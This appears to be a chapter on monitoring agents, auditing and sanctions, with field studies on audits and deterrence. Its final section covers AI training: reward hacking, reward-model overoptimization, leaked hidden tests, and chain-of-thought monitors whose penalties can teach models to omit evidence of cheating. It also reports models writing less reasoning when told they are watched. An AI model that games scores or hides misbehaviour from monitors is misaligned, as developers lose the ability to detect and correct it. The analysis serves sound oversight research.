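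Compliance with the pollution limits increased only slightly, and the increase is significant only at the 10% level. This seems to be because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves, and the board mainly punished extreme violations. Weaker follow-up does not appear to be the reason, since the officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from plants with extra inspections, and the files contain no sign that they treated those reports differently.

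Officials used their discretion heavily. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen by the board reduces pollution three times as much as a random one.

The same effect is easy to produce in the call centre. Suppose 10 of 100 branches cut off most of their callers and the overseer can check 20 branches. If she picks the 20 at random, she will find two of the ten on average. If she uses complaints to pick them and six of the ten are included, she will find six. She uses the complaints to decide where to look, but the fine still depends on the call-backs.

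The estimate that chosen visits are three times as effective comes from a model that assumes the board directs its inspectors to reduce pollution as much as possible. An official who kept inspectors away from a friend's plant would not fit that assumption. Duflo and colleagues also found that the board knew little about how much individual plants polluted, so even well-meant choices missed many violators. The overseer should therefore keep a few checks random. If she makes 15 checks on the branches with complaints and five on the other 80, she finds slightly fewer than five bad branches on average instead of six. But she learns over time whether complaints are a good guide, and no branch can be sure that she will never come.

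So the Gujarat results support discretion in choosing where to inspect. They provide little evidence about discretion in deciding whether to punish a violation an inspector has found, which is the kind the nurses' supervisors used.

### Mid Staffordshire

One organisation can also hold the warning data while another makes the decision. Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital in England were severely neglected, and some went without help to eat, drink or wash. The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, was applying for foundation status, which would give it more independence from the government. It had cut staff to improve its finances. Robert Francis, the barrister who chaired the public inquiry, reported in 2013 on why the regulators and health authorities had not stopped the neglect sooner.

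The Healthcare Commission oversaw the quality of care in English hospitals. A separate regulator, Monitor, decided which trusts could have foundation status and concentrated on their finances and governance. In April 2007, published figures put deaths at the trust 27% above the number expected for its patients. From that summer, the Commission also received alerts about deaths in particular groups of patients. The two regulators did not effectively share their information before Monitor approved the trust on 1 February 2008. The Commission began a full investigation the following month.

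Saving money on staff thus helped the trust meet the criterion that decided its status, while no rule required the decision to take account of the evidence of harm. The trust and the regional health authority also suggested that errors in recording diagnoses explained the high death figures, and the authority commissioned academics to examine how the figures were calculated. Such errors can distort these figures, and Francis himself warned against using them to calculate how many patients had died needlessly. But regulators could have visited the wards, and postponed the approval until they had done so, without proof of avoidable deaths.

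Francis recommended that a single regulator oversee finances, governance and the quality of care. This would make it easier to share information, but one organisation can still ignore its own evidence. A more direct solution would be a written condition barring Monitor from approving any trust with an open mortality alert until the Commission had investigated and closed the alert. The trust, which gained from delay under the actual arrangement, would then have had a reason to help the investigators finish.

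### Automatic triggers and their errors

American bank supervisors once had wide discretion over failing institutions. In the 1980s they allowed many insolvent savings banks to stay open, and politicians sometimes encouraged this. In 1987 five senators met regulators about the regulators' examination of Lincoln Savings, whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised money for the senators' campaigns. The government did not seize Lincoln until 1989, and its failure cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

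In 1991 Congress introduced prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to restrict a bank when its capital falls below fixed thresholds. If the bank's tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, supervisors generally have 90 days to close it. They can take another course only if they document why that would be better and the deposit insurer agrees, and the exception lapses after another 90 days unless they justify it again.

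This makes political favours harder, but it did not prevent heavy losses after 2008. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2011 that most banks that crossed the thresholds failed anyway. A bank's reported capital often falls only after its loans have gone bad, so the trigger came too late. The trigger also did not help at Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported equity left out most of its losses on bonds. Because an automatic rule ties the sanction to the measurement, a bad choice of measurement does more damage than it would if officials could use other evidence.

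Automatic rules also punish agents for noise. For example, if the call-centre overseer rings only 20 customers, a good branch may fall below 70% by chance. If she lets managers excuse such branches at their discretion, they may excuse their friends as well. Instead, whenever a branch appeals, she can ring a new sample of 200 customers and apply the same threshold.

| True share of problems solved | Below 70% in first sample of 20 | Below 70% in appeal sample of 200 | Fined if it appeals |
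|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | less than 0.1% | almost never |
| 60% | 75% | more than 99% | 75% |

The larger sample clears nearly every good branch and hardly any bad ones. It costs ten times as much per branch, but she pays for it only when a branch appeals. If too many bad branches appeal hoping to get lucky, she can charge the cost to those that lose. An appeal can correct errors without reintroducing the branch's own metric, as long as the panel bases its decision on better evidence of the same kind.

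A fine can achieve less when officials have discretion to excuse it. If a branch can get an excuse by spending €200 worth of a manager's time on persuasion, a fine of €600 deters it no more than a fine of €200 would. Raising the fine to €6,000 makes no difference to that branch, but branches without connections have to pay the full amount. Severe penalties may also make officials more willing to grant excuses. The nurses' supervisors, for example, had to consider suspending colleagues, while Seva Mandir only had to subtract 50 rupees a day.

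### Who may waive a sanction

Some waivers are unavoidable. A nurse may really have been vaccinating children in another village, or a storm may have cut a branch's telephone lines. Under a workable rule, a sanction takes effect on a fixed date unless someone independent of the agent finds, from evidence the agent did not produce, that the measurement was wrong or the agent could not have prevented the result.

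Excluding the agent's friends is not enough to make a waiver decision independent. The officials who excused the nurses also supervised them and had to face their complaints. In the call centre, the decision should not be made by a director whose bonus depends on closed calls, or by anyone who would have to replace the staff of a branch that closed. The overseer may also be a poor choice if a waiver would hide a mistake in her survey.

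The evidence has to bear on the failure in question. Monitor's financial figures, for example, could not show whether an alert about deaths was justified. If a nurse says she was at a meeting, the district office can supply the attendance list. If she says she was doing fieldwork, the waiver officer can check with a few of the families she says she visited. If no independent evidence is possible, the rules should provide for this in advance, perhaps by allowing everyone a small fixed number of unexplained days.

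An accepted excuse should also not count as good performance. In the example of the nurse with 12 monitored days, leaving out the five excused days gives an absence rate of 4/7, or 57%, and she loses pay. With enough excuses she could still avoid the penalty, so the charity should monitor another day for each excused day it leaves out. Days when a machine is broken should be treated the same way. In September 2007 Seva Mandir began requiring nurses to bring a broken machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days, so a nurse could no longer prolong the exemption by staying away.

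Whoever grants a waiver should record the reason, the evidence and an expiry date, and send the record to someone above the officials who bear the consequences of the sanction. In Udaipur, each excuse may have looked reasonable, but the total was easier to judge, since excuses and broken machines covered about a fifth of the contract nurses' monitored days at the start and kept increasing while attendance fell. Seva Mandir sent graphs of that increase to the chief medical officer, but he was one of the officials under pressure from the nurses, and the rules didn't require him to act. The graphs would have had some effect if the rules had limited the share of excused days and transferred all further waivers to an outside body once that limit was exceeded.

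## How often to measure and how large the sanction must be

Seva Mandir's cameras recorded every teacher on every school day, so a bonus of 50 rupees a day was enough to improve attendance. Most overseers can check only some of their agents at once. Even if officials never waive a sanction, it won't deter an agent who expects to escape the check, so an overseer who can't check everyone needs a larger sanction. How much larger depends on how much an agent gains by gaming the criterion and how often checks give the wrong result.

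### When gaming stops paying

Economists usually start from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects it to leave him better off than anything else he could do with his time and money. If the offence brings his income to Y, his expected utility is

pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction, F is the money value of the punishment, and U converts income into satisfaction. For someone who cares only about his average income, this comes to Y − pF.

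The formula leaves out mistaken convictions. In a later lecture, Becker added that the state should also consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people. An overseer has to include them even if she cares only about deterrence. Let q be the probability that she checks an agent, d the probability that a check finds gaming where there is some, and f the probability that it reports gaming where there is none. An agent that games gains g and pays qdF in fines on average, while a compliant agent pays qfF. Gaming therefore does not pay if

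q(d − f)F ≥ g.

False positives weaken deterrence because an agent who may be fined anyway has less to lose by gaming. If an agent is as likely to be fined when it doesn't game (f) as when it does (d), no fine will deter gaming, however large.

The gain g has to cover the same period as the check. It is one day's gain if the check reveals only what staff did that day, and a year's gain if the check covers a year of records.

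### Few checks and very large fines

If offenders respond only to the expected fine, pF, the government can halve the number of checks, double the fine and save money without losing any deterrence. Becker takes this to its limit, with a probability of conviction close to zero and an enormous punishment. A fine costs society almost nothing apart from the expense of collecting it, because somebody else receives the money.

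Becker also explains why governments should usually stop short of this. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe. Offenders who like risk also respond more to an increase in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment. Estimates he cites for seven American felonies mostly showed this pattern. They may not apply to companies, and an agent who dislikes risk responds more to the increase in punishment.

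False positives add another objection. The share of compliant agents that the overseer wrongly fines is qf. If she checks just often enough to deter gaming, this equals

(g/F) · f/(d − f),

so a larger fine means fewer wrongful punishments. But the average amount that each compliant agent wrongly pays is g · f/(d − f), which does not depend on F. A larger fine only concentrates the same total on fewer agents, and it may ruin them.

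### Three ways to check a branch

Suppose gaming is worth €100,000 a year to a branch of the call centre, about what five people would earn by cutting everybody off instead of staying just within the 70% rule. The fine is €1,000,000. The overseer can spend €20,000 interviewing a branch's customers at length, which detects 80% of gaming branches and wrongly condemns 5% of the others. Or she can spend €2,000 analysing telephone records to see how many customers ring again within a day, which detects only half of the gaming branches and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

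She can also analyse records first and then interview customers only at the branches that the analysis flags. If the errors of the two methods are independent, this detects 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of gaming branches and wrongly condemns 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of compliant ones.

| | Interviews | Records | Records, then interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate d | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| False-positive rate f | 5% | 20% | 1% |
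| Share of branches she must check each year | 13.3% | 33.3% | 25.6% |
| Cost per compliant branch | €2,667 | €667 | €1,538 |
| Wrongly fined, per 1,000 compliant branches | 6.7 | 66.7 | 2.6 |
| Average wrongful fine per compliant branch | €6,667 | €66,667 | €2,564 |

The combination costs less than interviews alone and leads her to punish fewer innocent branches, but it misses more than half of the gaming branches it checks. She compensates by checking more branches, which she can afford because most compliant branches never reach the interview stage.

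An overseer who answers only for her own budget would use records alone, because that is the best option for her budget. But wrongful fines then cost each compliant branch an average of €66,667, a hundred times what she spends. Switching to the combination costs an extra €13,600 for each wrongful fine it prevents, which is little compared with the €1,000,000 fine.

When deterrence works, most of the branches she punishes will be innocent. If only 20 of 1,000 branches still game, she will fine about 3 gaming branches and 65 compliant ones using records alone. With interviews, three quarters of the branches she fines are innocent, and with the combination, slightly more than half are. A low false-positive rate therefore does not mean that a fined branch is probably guilty, and branches need a way to appeal even when she uses the combination.

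All these figures depend on a detection rate that she can only estimate. If branches find a trick that lowers the interviews' detection rate from 80% to 60%, gaming is still profitable by about €27,000 a year when she checks 13.3% of branches, and she would have to check 18.2% to make it unprofitable. She can estimate the rate by asking a few branches to game the criterion and counting how many her staff catch. This test covers only the tricks she has thought of, so she should check more often than the formula requires.

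She can check less often if the evidence lasts. Suppose she keeps call recordings for three years and fines a branch separately for each year in which it gamed. If she checks 5% of branches a year, she has a 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% chance of examining a branch's calls from any given year at least once, which is enough for interviews. Each check would cost more because it would have to cover three years.

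### Which reports to verify

So far the overseer has chosen which branches to check without asking them anything, but agents' reports on themselves can help her choose. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a contract in which one party has an uncertain income that the other can learn only through a costly audit. Any payment due without an audit has to be a fixed sum, because otherwise the first party would report whichever income called for the smallest payment. Under the best contract with a fixed rule for when to audit, he pays that sum unless he reports a low income, in which case he pays less and is audited. Ordinary loans work like this, since a lender rarely inspects the accounts of a borrower who repays in full.

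An overseer could similarly charge every branch a flat fee and verify only those that claim a discount for good service. Branches that pay the full fee need no check because they have not lied to save money. The method avoids few audits if most branches claim the discount, and Townsend assumes that audits are always accurate.

Townsend also shows that random audits can be better than a fixed rule. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, find that under very general conditions a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers whose reports prove truthful. The overseer may also have too few inspectors to check everyone who makes a suspicious claim. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study agents who all want as much as possible of something the overseer hands out. Her best policy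 is to target random audits and to give some agents more or less than she ideally would, which makes lying less attractive.

### When the agent cannot pay the fine

A fine deters an agent only up to the amount the overseer can collect. Suppose a branch can pay no more than €100,000 and its customers are interviewed every year. If it games the criterion, it can expect to pay 0.75 × €100,000 = €75,000 more in fines than if it complies. Gaming is worth €100,000, so the branch still gains €25,000 on average. The other two methods deter gaming even less, and raising the nominal fine does not help.

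Rewards can fill the gap. If a branch that passes a check receives R, the condition becomes

q(d − f)(F + R) ≥ g.

If an interview is certain, a reward of €33,333 is just enough. It costs about €31,700 per compliant branch, plus €20,000 for the interviews, and head office could recover part of this by charging all branches. Alternatively, each branch could deposit €133,333 at the start of the year and lose it if it fails the check. But a deposit of that size also keeps out honest branches that can't raise the money.

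Head office could instead make gaming less profitable. If it paid 75 cents per closed call rather than €1, the gain from gaming would fall to €75,000, and the €100,000 fine would be just enough to deter it if interviews were certain to take place. Head office could also close a branch that fails, so the owner would lose future profits as well as cash. But Becker points out that most punishments other than fines also hurt people besides the offender, in this case the branch's staff and customers.

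### Keeping up the checks once agents comply

After a year in which every branch complied, interviews at €20,000 each will look like a waste of money. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, calls this a commitment problem. The threat of an audit makes agents behave, but when the audit is due, whoever made the threat no longer finds it worth the cost. If agents foresee this, the threat won't deter them. Random audits are especially easy to drop, because outsiders can hardly tell whether an agent was passed over by chance or because nobody drew a sample.

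One remedy is to give the decision to somebody with different incentives. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government that leaves audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on a few public totals can do as well as if it could bind itself to an audit policy. If the government keeps control and commits itself to the same totals, it does worse. The choice of totals matters, because a manager who earned a share of the fines would profit from false positives. The call-centre overseer could also draw the year's sample in public and later publish how many of the checks she completed.

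### Road audits in Indonesian villages

A field experiment in Indonesia tested the effect of raising the probability of a check almost to certainty while the sanction stayed weak. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically at a cost of about $8,900. Villages normally had a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group learned that the agency would certainly audit them and read its findings aloud at a village meeting.

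Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the auditors. After construction, engineers dug ten holes at random places in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimate of the road's cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material is always lost during building, so his team also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss. The engineers' results carried no sanction, and nobody told the villages about the survey in advance, so the survey served as an audit measure.

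On average, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in those that expected one. The difference is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.058). It is clearer when Olken includes smaller works such as drains and retaining walls, but one of his alternative calculations for the roads alone reduces it to 4.8 percentage points, which chance could explain. Each audit cost $335 and reduced losses by an estimated $468.

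Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist also had less money missing in the engineers' survey, so the auditors were not simply corrupt. But most of their findings concerned procedure, such as missing receipts, and hardly any could have supported a prosecution. In the deterrence condition, q was 1 but d was low. The sanction mattered too. Olken's estimates suggest that audits cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

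Officials cheated mainly on quantities of material and labour. The prices they reported were close to the true ones, probably because anyone can look up the price of a material like sand. In audited villages, officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine.

Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit at a much lower cost. The experiment can't confirm this, because it tested only audit rates of 4% and 100%.

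He also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. Inviting them to public meetings reduced the theft of wages but not of materials, perhaps because workers had a personal interest in getting paid. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out. The comments were more positive when neighbourhood heads did.

### Phone calls to farmers in Telangana

A much cheaper check worked in the Indian state of Telangana without any formal sanction. In May 2018 the state began giving about $0.9 billion in cheques to 5.7 million landowning farmers, and local agricultural officers handed them out at village meetings. For *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021), Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers. A senior official told the chosen officers that a call centre would ring at least 100 of their farmers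 and send the results to the officers and their supervisors.

The researchers measured the effect with bank records instead of the calls. In areas without the announcement, 83% of farmers eventually cashed their cheques. The announcement raised this share by 1.3 percentage points, which left 7.8% fewer farmers unpaid. The share paid before the monsoon, when farmers need money for seed, rose by 2.4 percentage points from 69%. Farmers without a listed phone number also benefited, so officers did not help only those who might receive a call.

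The calls cost $36,000 and delivered about $1 million more to farmers, or 3.6 cents for each extra dollar. This return is not directly comparable with that of the Indonesian audits, because money that farmers did not claim stayed with the government instead of disappearing. Muralidharan and colleagues value the social benefit at about four times the cost.

The officers received their reports only after farmers had cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash, so the improvement must have come from officers expecting the reports, perhaps because they cared about their reputation with their superiors. There was no rule about what would happen to officers who did badly, and the experiment covered only one round of payments. If nothing happens to the worst officers, the effect may fade, as it did with the nurses in Udaipur.

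The phone survey data would not have supported heavy penalties. Of the 20% of officers who looked worst in the survey, 47% were also among the worst 20% in the bank records. If the bank records are right, the calls detected 47% of the worst officers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. These rates are similar to those of the cheap check in the call-centre example. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that such data can show which officers need prompting but may be too unreliable for suspensions or promotions. A state could use the calls to decide where to send inspectors and base suspensions on what the inspectors find.

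### Errors that two checks share

Muralidharan and colleagues compared pairs of officers in the same district and found that the phone survey and the bank records ranked them differently in 31% of cases. They attribute 22 percentage points of this to the small number of calls and 9 to real differences between the two sources. With about 300 calls per area, the sampling part would fall to around 10 points. More calls would not reduce the other 9 points, because whatever makes farmers' answers differ from the bank's records affects every call.

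The same problem can spoil a two-stage check. Suppose a branch serves a region where the company has sold a faulty product. Even though the staff do all they can, customers call again within a day and later tell interviewers that their problem remains. The branch then fails both checks because of the faulty product.

If the errors in the call-centre example overlap as much as possible, the combination detects 50% of gaming branches instead of 40%, but it also condemns 5% of compliant ones instead of 1%. The overseer has to check only 22.2% of branches instead of 25.6%, but she wrongly fines 11.1 per 1,000 compliant branches instead of 2.6, which is worse than using interviews alone. To see whether the errors overlap, she could run both checks on branches she knows to be compliant, such as those where her own staff have answered the phones for a month. If the errors do overlap, a less accurate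 second check that fails for different reasons may protect innocent branches better.

### Harm that appears late or hardly ever

Some harm takes years to appear, as outcome trials in medicine show, and a distant fine deters less. If an agent discounts the future at 10% a year, a fine of €1,000,000 in five years is worth about €621,000 to him today. The overseer would then have to interview customers at 21.5% of branches instead of 13.3%. If there is also an even chance that the responsible manager will have left by then and pay nothing, she would have to interview customers at 43% of branches. Holding back part of his pay until the results are in would avoid some of this increase, since he could not leave with the money.

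Rare disasters are harder still. Suppose neglecting safety saves a factory €100,000 a year and raises its yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. If the government fines factories only after explosions, d is 0.005 and f is 0.001, so the fine has to be at least €25 million. Few factories could pay that, least of all after an explosion, and 95% of the factories that neglect safety would go ten years without an explosion.

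The government can't learn much from the whole industry's accident record either. If all 100 factories in a region neglected safety, there would still be a 61% chance of a year without an explosion. The government has to sanction something it can observe more often, such as untested valves or disabled alarms, and rely on engineering tests to show that these raise the risk of an explosion. Near misses are also more frequent than explosions, but if the government fines factories for the near misses they report, they will report fewer.

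## AI systems trained against a score

An AI model can end up gaming a score without knowing the score exists, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A factory manager who hides near misses, by contrast, has to know about the fine and plan around it. In this section, the model is the agent and the company that develops it is its first overseer.

### How a check becomes part of the training

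A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The developer then usually applies reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers to a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that tests code. For tasks without a clear right answer, it is often a reward model, a second AI model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer.

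Suppose a coding model writes notes while it works on a task. It can attempt the task honestly, which earns an average reward of 0.4 because it often fails, or cheat in a way that the grader scores as 1. The developer adds a monitor that reads the notes and the code and subtracts 1 from the reward whenever it detects cheating. The monitor detects 80% of the cheating that the notes mention and 10% of the rest.

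| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheating that the notes mention | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cheating that the notes leave out | 1 | 0.9 |

Without the penalty, training favours cheating equally whether or not the notes mention it. Adding the penalty makes training favour cheating that the notes leave out, so the developer loses its best evidence. The penalty would make honesty the most rewarding behaviour only if the monitor caught more than 60% of such cheating.

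### A score that rises while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before the reward model's scores become unreliable. Human judgments were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimized a language model against one of them and tracked the scores the gold model gave its answers.

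The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Ordinary noise in the small model can't explain the fall, because with noise alone the gold score would have kept rising, only more slowly than the small model predicted.

Gao and colleagues expressed the amount of optimization as a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they started. If the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score follows

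R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial benefit of optimization and β determines how fast the harm grows. The best distance is α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, numbers chosen for illustration, this is 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. Keeping the best of 60,000 would lower the gold score by about 7%. Under reinforcement learning, the curve is d(α − β log d), which also peaks and then declines. The researchers had guessed the formula for the best of n from data up to n = 1,000 before they tested it successfully up to 60,000.

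Larger reward models and more labels improved gold scores. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point did no more than stopping training early would have, although this result may depend on the settings. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. So the larger model did not game the score more, though both models are very small by current standards.

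Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits them well, and that correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. A developer would also like to know how much further it can safely optimize with more human comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect.

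In practice, developers have no gold model and see only a score that keeps rising. To know when to stop, they need an audit measure, such as fresh human judgments that are never used in training.

### What the score leaves out

The gold score shows how much overall quality suffers, but not which qualities. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to this question. An answer has N qualities, the score covers only K of them, and the model divides a fixed amount of effort, such as computing time, among all N. For each quality, w is its value to the developer and r is its weight in the score. A further number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the score, as opposed to the developer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. The distortion index of a quality that the score covers is

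D = λ·(r/w) + (1 − λ).

For a quality that the score omits, it is 1 − λ.

Suppose the call centre trains a model to answer customers in writing. The centre values a friendly tone, correct advice and an honest admission when the model could not solve the problem equally, so w is 1 for each. The raters could not check most of the advice in the training answers, so the score gives tone a weight of 2, correctness a weight of 0.5 and admissions a weight of 0. If λ is 0.6 and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model behaves as follows.

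| Quality | Distortion index | Share of effort (ideal: 33%) | Quality relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 1.6 | 80% | 155% |
| Correct advice | 0.7 | 15% | 68% |
| Honest admissions | 0.4 | 5% | 39% |

The total value is only 13% below the ideal, because the extra friendliness makes up for part of the loss. An overall rating would therefore hide most of the damage to honest admissions.

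A developer with access to its reward model can calculate how the score responds to each quality, which employers can seldom do for their own incentive schemes. But the developer has to think of the qualities first, and it also has to estimate λ. Wang and Huang would estimate λ by comparing the trained model's behaviour with and without evaluation, which is difficult if the model can detect evaluations.

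They are also wrong to say that a quality the score covers gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. Total effort is fixed, so a quality's index matters only relative to the others. If the score gave tone and correctness a weight of 0.9 each, both would have an index of 0.94, yet each would get 46% of the effort, well above the ideal third.

Their other main result concerns models that use tools, such as a browser or a payment system. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools there are at least

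N = T + α·T(T − 1)/2

qualities, where α is now the share of pairs that interact. If the developer can afford only a fixed number of checks per tool, the share of qualities it covers eventually shrinks towards zero. With five checks per tool and α = 1, it can cover at most 91% of the qualities for 10 tools and 10% for 100. With α = 0.1, it can still cover up to 84% for 100 tools, and coverage falls to 10% only at 1,000.

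The result assumes that α stays constant as the number of tools grows, although a large collection may contain many unrelated tools. It also assumes that every combination needs its own check, but a developer could instead have examiners grade a random sample of complete tasks, whichever tools they involve. Wang and Huang object that a single overall score controls only one direction of behaviour and leaves the rest free. But in Baker's model, one number is enough if it points in the same direction as the goal. The hard part is finding examiners whose overall grades do so, and counting qualities doesn't measure this.

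Wang and Huang offer proofs rather than experiments, but they propose testing whether unscored qualities get worse when the same model is given more tools. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable model would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

### Hidden tests that leak

A developer can try to protect a test by hiding its questions from the model. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove how much protection this gives. They reward a model for every reduction in its prediction error on a fixed hidden test and penalize it for every increase. If the error goes from 3.0 to 2.5, back up to 2.8 and then down to 2.2, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. These add up to 0.8, the total improvement. Without the penalties, the model would earn 1.1, and it could earn more by repeatedly forgetting and relearning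 the same thing.

A test with a limited number of questions measures the error imprecisely. If the measurement is never off by more than Δ for any version of the model that training could reach, the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however long training lasts. The total depends only on the first and last measurements. In the experiments, Δ was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving Δ takes about four times as many questions.

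Reported scores can make the guarantee worthless, because they allow training to produce a model that fits the particular questions. Someone who changes one guess at a time and keeps each change that raises the score will eventually have the right answers to the hidden questions without learning anything about the subject. A developer that tries many versions of a model and keeps the best scorers does much the same unintentionally. Mittal and Gupta simulated an attack that requested a score 8,000 times on a 200-item test. They compared improvement on this test with improvement on fresh items under five rules for releasing the score. The limit of 2Δ was 1.64.

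| What the tester releases | Excess improvement on the reused test | Attacks that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Score on a fresh subsample each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| New score only when it clearly beats the best so far | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score in total | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Fresh subsamples kept the excess only slightly below the limit. Rounding the scores removed the excess, but a developer that sees only rounded scores will also miss small real improvements. Longer tests also helped. The attack always succeeded with up to 800 items and never with 3,200 or more. These results cover only one simple kind of attack on grid puzzles, so the attack's failures don't show that these rules would stop a cleverer one.

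Release rules do not help once the questions get into the training data. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a small test, its measured performance improved by 2.39 while its true performance fell by 1.50. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. A high score on those problems may therefore partly reflect memorization.

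### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only actions and answers. The text serves the same purpose as the notes in the coding example, so penalizing a model for what it writes in its chain of thought could train it to leave out evidence of misbehaviour.

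OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run with its most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one of the guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. A separate monitor should watch for misaligned actions, and a serious alarm should notify a person and pause the run. This separation resembles Neal's proposal to use separate school tests for incentives and for measurement. Developers also have to check that the separation holds, since OpenAI has disclosed that graders had access to the reasoning during part of some recent models' training.

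Even then, the monitor has some influence on the model. If engineers train ten candidates and keep the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they may select the best-behaved model or the one that hides its misbehaviour best. But choosing one model from ten exerts far less pressure than using a grade to adjust the model throughout training.

Reasoning may not stay informative even if graders never see it. In March 2026 the evidence looked reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which models had to write their reasoning in a certain way, for example without a particular word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, so it could hardly have disguised its reasoning on purpose.

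Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to change its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The March figure is not directly comparable, because longer reasoning is harder to control. When testers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

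Astra can change its reasoning when instructed to, but it may rarely do so in ordinary work. OpenAI also reported that Astra set off about half as many serious alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, the number of alarms depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks, a monitor that catches 80% of cases will raise an alarm in 0.8% of tasks, and one that catches 40% will do so in 0.4%. Fewer alarms from a less monitorable model are therefore weak evidence of better behaviour, to the extent that the monitor relies on written reasoning.

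In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The March study had found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced control more than tenfold, so the effect of reinforcement learning on control probably depends on how the developer does it.

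OpenAI has since proposed common capability thresholds for the industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. To cross the first one, a developer would mainly have to show that it can monitor the model. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. A threshold based on such values would have the same weakness as capital requirements based on the German banks' own risk estimates.

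### Models that recognize tests

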